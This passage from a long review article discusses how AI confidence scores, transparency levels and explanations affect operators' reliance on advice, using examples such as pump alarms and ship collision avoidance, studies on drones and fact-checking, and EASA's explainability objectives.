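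A calibrated score can help an operator as much as an explanation can if the score uses all the information in the readings and the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't. The operator then needs only the chance of a fault and the two costs to choose the better action.

In several experiments, people responded more to an AI's confidence than to its explanations. In *Engaging with AI*, showing confidence levels helped people follow right suggestions and reject wrong ones, while written explanations helped little. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), which Nizri and colleagues review, found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability, while explanations made no noticeable difference. But the scores alone didn't improve the final decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*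 (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (p < 0.001), but explaining either its uncertainty or its verdict had no measurable effect on their confidence (p = 0.65).

Explanations can help more when people can compare them with the case at hand. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to an AI's answer to a question. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

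Confidence displays also have side effects. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's. This helps overconfident people when the AI's score is lower than their own confidence, but makes them more overconfident when it is higher. Showing uncertainty in finer detail isn't necessarily safer, because in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking it on small pieces of an answer's text made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors.

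High confidence can also make people less willing to accept a recommendation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people's ratings differed most from the AI's when the AI was very confident that someone was lying. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since an extreme rating leaves more room to disagree.

### When the model is confidently wrong

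In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the model classified one cancer as benign with 94% confidence, although 86% of participants had identified it correctly before seeing the AI's answer. Calibration can't prevent such errors. A calibrated system is right in 85 of every 100 cases to which it assigns 85% confidence, but the score doesn't show which 15 are wrong. Running a model many times doesn't solve the problem either, because every run can make the same mistake.

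A loose vibration sensor at the plant would have the same effect, because the software calculates the score from the faulty reading. The operator needs separate evidence about the sensor, such as a line chart of recent vibration.

The software should also check separately for unfamiliar cases. It can measure how far the current readings are from those of past alarms, or count the past alarms from the same type of pump. If there are only three, the display should replace the 70% with a message such as "Too few past alarms to estimate the risk. Inspect the pump."

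## Fit explanations to live control and time pressure

Navigators, air traffic controllers and people who supervise several drones at once have to decide while the situation is changing. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres while its navigator spends a minute reading an explanation. A navigator who studies the explanation of one encounter may also miss a second ship. Designers of explanations for live control therefore have to weigh what an explanation adds to the decision against what the operator stops watching to read it.

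### The plan, the reasons and the expected outcome

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: noticing the things that matter, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do. A navigator might notice a ship to starboard, realise that its course crosses their own, and expect it to pass dangerously close.

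In 2014, Chen and colleagues used this theory to set out what a display should show about an automated system. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes their situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which has three levels. Level 1 covers the system's goal, current state and proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasons for that action, such as constraints, risks and trade-offs between options. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is.

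In an invented example, ship A is heading north at 12 knots. Ship B is 2.0 nautical miles east and 2.4 north of it, heading west at the same speed. Ship A's navigator wants to pass other ships at a distance of at least one mile.

| Level | Content | Text of the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | Turn 40° to starboard now. Return to course when ship B is clear. |
| 2 | Reasons | Ship B is crossing from starboard, so own ship must give way. Without a turn, B passes 0.28 miles away in 11 minutes. A turn to port would cross its bow. |
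| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | After the turn, B passes 1.3 miles away in 8 minutes. If B also turns 20° to port, 0.8 miles. |

The distances come from ship B's position and velocity as seen from the navigator's ship:

d = |x·v_y − y·v_x| / √(v_x² + v_y²)

Here x and y are B's distances to the east and north, and v_x and v_y are its relative speeds in those directions. Without a turn, B appears to move west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots, so the passing distance is |2.0 × (−12) − 2.4 × (−12)| / 17.0, or 0.28 miles. After the turn, B appears to move west at 19.7 knots and south at 9.2 knots, so the passing distance is 1.33 miles. The calculation ignores the time the ship takes to turn.

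By the same formula, the passing distance shrinks by about 90 metres if the navigator spends 30 seconds reading before starting the turn. The distance will still be a full mile if the turn starts within about three and a half minutes, so the navigator has time to read all three levels, provided that nothing else needs attention.

Chen and colleagues suggested that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). An experienced navigator already knows the give-way rule, so leaving it out loses little. But "turn 40° to starboard, passing distance 1.3 miles" would look just as good if the system had failed to detect a fishing boat on that side. A small plot of the vessels the system has taken into account would reveal the omission faster than a sentence would. The three levels aren't a ready-made order for layered disclosure, because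 the fact that could change the decision may belong to any of them.

### Early experiments with unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues published an influential test of the model in 2016. Participants directed unmanned vehicles on missions, and a system recommended one of two plans. The simplest display showed only the plans. A second display added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. A third also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

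According to Bhaskara's review, participants used the system properly 87% of the time when it showed reasons for its plans and 89% when it also showed uncertainty. Adding reasons to the plans had raised the rate by 11%, so reasons account for nearly all of the gain. Response time and workload did not change measurably. The third display, which added uncertainty, tested only part of level 3 because it did not cover the full expected outcome.

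Adding more information did not reliably help in the other early studies. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy with the help of messages such as "Change to convoy path recommended. Activity in area: Dense Fog". Adding the time of the fog report did not further increase correct decisions and seemed to make the advice more ambiguous, understandably, since an operator who learns that a report is an hour old has to guess whether the fog has cleared. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

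### Navigators took longer to understand the reasons

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 34 professional navigators, who are a closer match for the ship example. Each had to interpret what an automatic collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 situations, which included simple and complex traffic. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

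More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic otherwise reduced awareness, but with the added information it did not reduce their understanding of the system's reasoning. However, the navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical uses. The task was to understand the system, so these results don't show whether navigators would have accepted good manoeuvres and refused bad ones.

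### More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice caught

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each one. Rain and other conditions on the map changed these figures. A system recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

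The basic display showed the recommendation and how much weight each factor carried. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the system rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it had adjusted the figures for the conditions on the map. If the system had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a participant could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. The researchers also put harmless errors into a tenth of the cases where the recommendation was right, so that participants couldn't rely on rejecting the advice whenever they saw an error.

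With the detailed display, participants accepted more of the right recommendations, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more, but they did not reject more of the wrong recommendations.

The researchers describe such results with two measures from signal detection theory. H is the share of right recommendations that operators accept, and F is the share of wrong ones that they accept:

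Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × {z(H) + z(F)}

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is zero. A higher d′ means operators are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means they are more inclined to agree with advice.

Suppose operators accept 88% of right recommendations (H) and 30% of wrong ones (F). Their sensitivity, d′, is 1.70 and their response criterion, c, is −0.33. If an explanation raises H to 92% and leaves F at 30%, d′ rises to 1.93 and c falls to −0.44. Sensitivity has improved, although the operators catch no more bad advice. For a collision-avoidance system, a designer should ask for H and F separately, because wrongly refusing a good turn may delay the ship by a few minutes, while accepting a bad one may lead to its loss.

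The result also suggests why reasons sped up the students and slowed down the navigators. The students had to adjust and compare the figures anyway, and the charts spared them that work. The navigators only had to understand the system, so its reasoning gave them more to take in. If this is right, reasons save time when they replace a calculation that the operator would otherwise do. The danger is that the operator then adopts any mistakes in the system's calculation.

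### A confidence label shifted decisions without improving them

For about half of the 131 students, the system's recommendations were also labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which participants had learned meant 90% and 60%. After a "somewhat confident" recommendation, they decided more slowly and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. The losses from rejecting right advice roughly cancelled the gains from rejecting wrong advice, and participants with labels did no better overall than those without. The detailed display didn't help them use the labels better, although a low-confidence label should have been a good cue to check the charts.

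The percentages partly explain this. A person who knows only the label should follow the advice in both cases, because 60% is still better than even. The label could help only by prompting a check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots got advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, and some pilots did the opposite of what it recommended, which would have been right 75% of the time.

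### Letting operators choose the level

If reading takes time, letting operators ask for reasons when they want them seems sensible. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments on the same kind of task, with 73 and 88 students and a system that was right 80% of the time. Each student used the basic display, the detailed display, and a version that let them choose.

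Students chose the detailed display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing a display. Missions on which they chose the detailed display had an average rating of 5.5, and the others averaged 3.9. Higher stakes made no clear difference. Students chose the detailed display on 40% of high-risk missions, where mistakes cost them more of their bonus, and on 37% of low-risk missions.

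Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed display. It also came with a higher workload on the NASA Task Load Index in the first experiment, but not in the second, which used a different workload scale. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not be good enough at judging when they need help, but hesitate to say that students chose detail too rarely. The students chose it on harder missions, so their accuracy with and without it is hard to compare.

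The fixed displays produced a weaker contrast than the group had found before. In the first experiment, the detailed display raised acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92%, or about three more right decisions per 100 recommendations, 80 of which were right. Sensitivity didn't improve reliably, and participants were more inclined to agree. In the second experiment, the detailed display had no measurable advantage among students who used it in the first block of 50 missions, but it improved sensitivity (p = 0.03) and speed (p = 0.02) among those who used it in the last block. People may need practice before they can read such a display quickly, which is a reason to train operators on the explanations as well as on the system.

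Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones. Across the six, the detailed display raised acceptance of right advice, sensitivity, usability ratings and trust, and lowered decision time and workload. Rejection of wrong advice didn't improve, and bias towards agreeing increased. This is good evidence for this kind of display in this kind of task, but it comes from one laboratory, one task and mostly young students.

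*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites exceptions in both directions. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and lowered sensitivity. In one by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency helped people reject wrong advice, but only in blocks of missions where they knew the system was less reliable. Operators probably look at the reasons more critically when they expect mistakes.

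### When the operator has other things to watch

Unlike the students, real supervisors rarely make one decision at a time. The air traffic experts who saw heat maps had this concern when they complained of clutter.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 qualified US Army aviators do four tasks at once. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over some of the work. In half of the sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why.

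Showing this information increased workload (p = 0.002), and aviators became less efficient at managing the tasks and monitoring the systems. Contrary to the transparency model, they also understood the situation less well and were worse at projecting what would happen next (p = 0.005). Trust did not clearly change (p = 0.098). Letting aviators decide when the automation took over did more for their understanding than the display did. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the information by default and showing it on demand or in particular phases of flight.

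The automation in this study took over tasks instead of recommending a decision, so nobody had to accept or reject advice. A better-designed display might have taken less attention. Still, the study is the best evidence here that an explanation can harm work elsewhere on the screen. A test that gives operators only the explained decision would not reveal this harm. At sea, a fair test would include a second ship that starts approaching while the navigator is reading the explanation about the first.

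### Why the reviews disagree

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three reviews, published between 2020 and 2023, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking more time or adding workload. However, Rajabiyazdi considered the existing narrative reviews inadequate and, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled the measured effects on task performance from ten studies. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from them that transparency improves performance on average.

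These positions conflict less than they seem to. A narrative review can report that many studies found a benefit without estimating its size or how much it varies, whereas a meta-analysis has to estimate both. With ten studies of different tasks, the average may be too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Failing to find an average benefit is not evidence that transparency does nothing.

The studies also measure different outcomes, and situation awareness can improve while decisions stay the same. Loft's experiments count accepting more correct advice as better performance, but a study that scored only the detection of wrong advice would have found no gain from the same display. Bhaskara points out that the amount of information at each transparency level also differs between studies, so one experiment's "high transparency" may resemble another's middle level.

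Differences between students and experts don't fully explain the results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three studies with licensed crews in full nuclear plant simulators. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* counts the nuclear work and the navigators' experiment among studies of experts that have generally supported transparency. But the Army aviators were also experts, and they did worse. The operator's other tasks, and whether the reasons save a calculation, seem more likely to matter than expertise alone.

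The pooled average is of limited use to a designer. A display like the one in Loft's experiments will probably help operators accept good advice, but the designer should assume that it won't help them catch bad advice until a test shows otherwise.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned similar ideas into objectives for companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems. The objectives below are from Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA calls them a first set and not definitive guidance. They apply from level 1B upward, where level 1B means AI that helps a person decide, such as a tool that recommends where to divert a flight. These levels describe the AI's role and are unrelated to the three levels of transparency.

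| Quality | What the company should do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Establish what explanation each relevant output needs | EXP-10 |
| Clarity | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | EXP-11 |
| Relevance | Let the user assess whether the decision or action is appropriate | EXP-12 |
| Abstraction, or amount of detail | Fit it to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system; let users adjust it where the system allows | EXP-13, EXP-14 |
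| Timing | Decide when the explanation appears, and provide more on request | EXP-15, EXP-16 |
| Validity | Ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid | EXP-17 |
| Operating limits | Train users to handle warnings about unfamiliar conditions or low confidence, and report unsafe conditions in time for them to act | EXP-18, EXP-19 |

Texts newer than Issue 02 were still proposals in September 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) listed a proposed Issue 03 from June 2026 and draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, from November 2025. EASA (2026) invited comments on Issue 03 until 12 August. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow the draft specifications in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards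 separate requirements for different areas of aviation. A company applying for approval should therefore check for later versions before relying on the wording of Issue 02.

EASA treats training as a kind of explanation given in advance, because users draw on it to interpret what the system does. During operation, the system should tell the crew about an action beforehand if the action affects how they fly. For example, the crew needs to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the aircraft will handle differently. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and allows it to come afterwards. Loft's experiments support the emphasis on training, and van de Merwe and colleagues' results support the caution about urgent situations.

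The advice on detail is more doubtful. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept fewer details, while those with little trust may ask for more. But users who trust an unreliable system too much most need a reason to doubt it. Users may like being able to adjust the detail, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from it. EASA's suggested contents for an explanation include goals, reasoning, context, trade-offs and data sources, but omit the predicted outcome, which Chen and colleagues considered one of the two things an operator needs when time is short.

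EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not validity. EXP-17 doesn't specify whether a valid explanation must be faithful to the system or correct about the world. In the students' task, a chart that left out the rain was faithful to the system's calculation but wrong about the weather. Adding the rain to the chart would have removed the participants' clue that the recommendation was wrong.

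## Let the operator check the recommendation, and get them to do it

The students in Loft's experiments could have spotted a wrong recommendation by comparing the system's chart with the rain on the map, but they caught no more errors with the chart than without it. To catch a wrong recommendation, an operator needs both a way to check it and a reason to make the effort, and designers often supply only the way to check.

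### The case for verifiability

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the ideal case, such as the highlighted path in their maze example, to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take enormous work but checking one is quick.

Small changes to the maze make checking much harder. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the person can tell that this path is wrong but not whether the maze has a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit hardly helps, because the person still has to find the way to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help, though they haven't tested this.

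Advice that people can verify is useful even when it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly and gets help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. If they can always tell when the system is right, they can accept its answer for that 10% of images and identify the rest themselves. Their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If they couldn't verify the answers, they would do best to ignore the system.

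To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Did person and system together beat either alone? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes come from one maze task and four question-answering tasks, which may have suited teamwork for other reasons. The classification is also hard to apply to a new task, because designers have no measure of whether an explanation will be verifiable. Fok and Weld count a written rationale as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law-school logic questions.

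### Can an explanation help without verifying anything?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object to this argument because an explanation that doesn't directly reveal the truth, such as whether the pump is faulty, can still help through its correlation with other things the operator knows. Suppose the display at the water plant shows that vibration jumped within a second. That doesn't verify anything by itself, but an operator who saw a technician working next to the sensor an hour ago can now suspect a loose sensor.

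Guo and colleagues add that a general statement about the system's accuracy can help even though it is the same for every case. An operator who reads that the system is often wrong about new pumps may pay more attention to the sound of the pump.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can help by making a recommendation easier to check, even if it doesn't settle whether the recommendation is right. Guo and colleagues describe operators who use an explanation to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right, which seems much the same as a partial check.

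The two papers also use different standards of success. Both accurately describe the experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Fok and Weld count it as a failure because people with explanations didn't beat the system alone, while Guo and colleagues count it as a gain because highlighting words raised people's accuracy by 0.10.

Researchers still disagree about explanations that give little information about the case at hand but change how operators use their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues have the better argument, since the technician example shows that an explanation can help operators without letting them check the recommendation. But Fok and Weld's rule is safer for a designer who wants operators to catch individual errors, because an explanation that works through correlation helps only operators who happen to know the other fact, and the designer can't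 count on that.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even an easy check takes some effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check them. Many other researchers at the time blamed overreliance on mental shortcuts that explanations couldn't overcome.

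They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

| Change | Effect on how often people followed wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to a small or medium maze | No clear change |
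| Highlighted path added to a large maze | Fell |
| Path written as "left, up, right" instead of highlighted | Rose, to about the level with no explanation |
| Path turned blue after crossing a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Bonus for each right answer raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

The results fit the cost-benefit account well, except that the highlighted path did not help in medium mazes, where the researchers had also expected it to. In the last study, people also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

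But wrong answers were unusually easy to spot in the mazes, because everybody knows that a path can't cross a wall, and every wrong answer showed a path that did. At the water plant, a wrong recommendation may come with readings that all look typical of a faulty pump. A clearer display would then make the reasons easier to read, but it wouldn't help the operator see the mistake.

The same reasoning shows when an operator should check. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong and c the cost of the time a check takes. The check catches a share s of wrong recommendations, each of which would have cost L. It also leads the operator to reject a share e of right recommendations, each at a cost of M. Checking pays if

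p × s × L − (1 − p) × e × M > c

Suppose a check at the water plant catches 80% of wrong recommendations and makes the operator reject 5% of correct ones. The other figures come from the plant's past alarms, and all values are in cost units per recommendation.

| | "Shut down" | "Carry on" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | 30% | 3.3% |
| Cost of following it when wrong | 1 | 10 |
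| Saved by catching wrong recommendations | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Lost by rejecting right ones | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Net value before counting time | −0.11 | 0.22 |

The operator should check recommendations to carry on, although they are rarely wrong, and follow recommendations to shut down without checking them. If a minute of the operator's attention is worth 0.1 units, checking a recommendation to carry on is worthwhile if it takes less than about two minutes and ten seconds. Checking a recommendation to shut down does more harm than good even if it takes no time, because wrongly clearing a faulty pump is ten times as bad as a needless shutdown. To avoid net harm, the operator would have to reject no more than 3.4% of correct recommendations to shut down.

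If an operator follows every recommendation to shut down, 30% of those recommendations will be wrong, and following the wrong ones counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld think this is a poor way to judge people. They prefer to judge whether the operator relied on whichever party was more likely to be right given what was known at the time, which they call strategy-graded reliance. By that standard, this operator did nothing wrong by following every recommendation to shut down.

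### The source, selected passages or a model's explanation

A common check is to compare an AI's answer with its source document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people do this. Their 162 US participants read tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about protecting threatened animals. For each article, they judged five answers, such as the location and main finding of the study it described. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

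The AI's real answers had all been right, so the researchers asked the model for plausible wrong ones as well. For an article about a Scottish bird, for instance, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada. Each participant got one kind of support:

- the full article as a PDF, with a search function
- three paragraphs from the article, which software had chosen for their overlap in wording with the answer
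- a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
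| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Participants who saw the model's explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, when they should have accepted about 70%. Someone who looked only at speed, accuracy and workload would miss this and choose the model's explanation. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and people felt equally confident with each kind of support.

Combining accuracy with acceptance gives a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the averages imply the following rates.

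| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

People who were given the model's explanation missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy hardly shows this, because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. Irons and colleagues tested the wrong answers separately and found that people caught fewer of them with the model's explanation than with the article or the passages (p < 0.001 for both).

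With a more accurate system, the model's explanation would look like the best of the three kinds of support, even though it was the worst at exposing errors. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 95% of answers correctly with the explanation, 90% with the full article and 84% with the passages.

The researchers excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened the supporting information, so the figures describe people who looked at it and were still misled. Irons and colleagues connect this with older automation research, which found that software usually does less damage when it only gathers information than when it also suggests a decision. Like software that only gathers information, the passages left participants to decide for themselves whether the answer matched the article.

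Part of the effect probably comes from how the researchers presented the explanations. They told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and say whether it was correct. In fact, the model that produced the answers also wrote the explanations, and the researchers had asked it to justify each answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. An accurate label, or a model instructed to look for mistakes, might have done less harm.

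Passages also have a weakness. When an answer drew together several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people with the passages accepted it less often than people with the full article. Three paragraphs may not have contained everything the answer mentioned, so participants may have rejected answers they couldn't confirm. On these answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the model's explanation (p = 0.02). They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). For short facts such as a location, accuracy hardly depended on the kind of support.

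The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals might check more carefully. Still, a designer at the water plant should take the result seriously. If the recommendation depends on a maintenance record, the screen should show the entry and link to the whole log, not just give a paragraph about what the log implies.

### The best support differs by task

A model's explanation is not always the worst choice. The April 2026 paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports two further experiments that compared kinds of support on different tasks. In each experiment, the AI was right about six of ten questions.

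In one experiment, 100 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI. Adding an explanation, a heat map or the probability of each answer to the AI's answer made no measurable difference. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probabilities, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

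In the other experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test.

| Support | Right answers overall | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

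Only the group given the language model's explanation beat the AI's own 60%. They followed more good advice and corrected more bad advice, and few explanation formats have achieved both.

One plausible reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check. People can compare a written argument about a logic question with the question line by line, but they have to match a written description of a visual pattern to the picture piece by piece, as with the maze directions ("left, up, right"). The experiments did not test this reason directly, but if it is right, explanations should use the same form as the evidence the operator has to check.

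The results on the logic questions also fit poorly with Fok and Weld's table, which lists rationales for this kind of question as not allowing verification. A better explanation may have made the same kind of task easier to check. But nobody in the experiment answered the logic questions without AI, so it can't show that people do better with the system than alone.

Each group had only 20 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the puzzle experiment, the explanations came from a different model than the probabilities, so the models' different mistakes could explain some of the gap. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction on the logic questions, which suggests a copying error.

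### Evidence one click away

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never opened the sources linked to an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people behaved very differently when the evidence was part of the screen. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate the energy it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open two documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

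One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third got no explanation.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

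Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. This fits the cost-benefit account, because the evidence was in the window and participants could check it without leaving the task. They also had little else to do. In early trials, participants had read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers redesigned the task to draw attention back to the AI. A busy operator would probably open fewer documents.

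People who got explanations opened fewer documents, but the groups did not measurably differ in how often they used the AI's verdict. The explanations seem to have saved some reading without making people more gullible. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model's explanation replaced the article, so a suspicious reader had nothing to compare it with. Keeping the evidence next to the explanation makes it possible to catch the AI's mistakes. One participant in the fact-checking study wrote that reading the explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

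Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI. That may well be true, but their experiment can't show it, because every group had the evidence. The choices participants were given also make them look more careful than they might be at work. They lost nothing by choosing "Do more research", whereas an operator who asks for more research during an alarm leaves a possibly failing pump running.

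Evidence can also mislead. When the researchers removed the sources' names, some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. At the water plant, a reading of 7.4 seems more reliable than "high vibration", but a loose sensor also produces precise numbers. The display should show where each reading came from and when a technician last tested the sensor.

### Making people think before they accept

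If people won't check on their own, a designer can interrupt them. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three for AI advice. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

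The 199 participants were shown photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and explained its replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explained advice, shown at once | Explained advice with a forcing function |
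|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions cut overreliance by a quarter, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much better without it. The gain on those meals did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy by about five points on meals where the AI was right, because they made people doubt all advice equally. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing functions, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

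People rated the system as more complex with forcing functions (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower with forcing functions, but neither difference was significant. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation is the paper's evidence for the claim it is often remembered for, that people dislike the designs that protect them best.

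Another concern was that people who enjoy effortful thinking may benefit more than others. When the AI was wrong, they improved from 2% to 11% at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right. Others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the ingredient alone.

Newer results suggest that making people decide first is weak protection against wrong advice. *Engaging with AI* had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. In 203 cases, a participant first answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer. The participant switched to a wrong answer in 94 of those cases, or 46%. Answering first may have helped some people notice that they disagreed with the AI, but they still had to work out which answer was right.

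After seeing the AI's answer, each participant in that study got one of six kinds of further support. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI asked questions meant to prompt reflection on its suggestion (p = 0.30) or when people were asked to state how confident they were (p = 0.67). It did improve significantly when people were shown the AI's confidence (p = 0.004). The researchers suggest that the questions overloaded people, but this is a guess. With 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, and the researchers compared each group only with its own earlier answers.

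A 30-second wait at each of 1,000 pump alarms adds a total of eight hours and 20 minutes. Operators who learn that the wait is artificial may also do something else during it.

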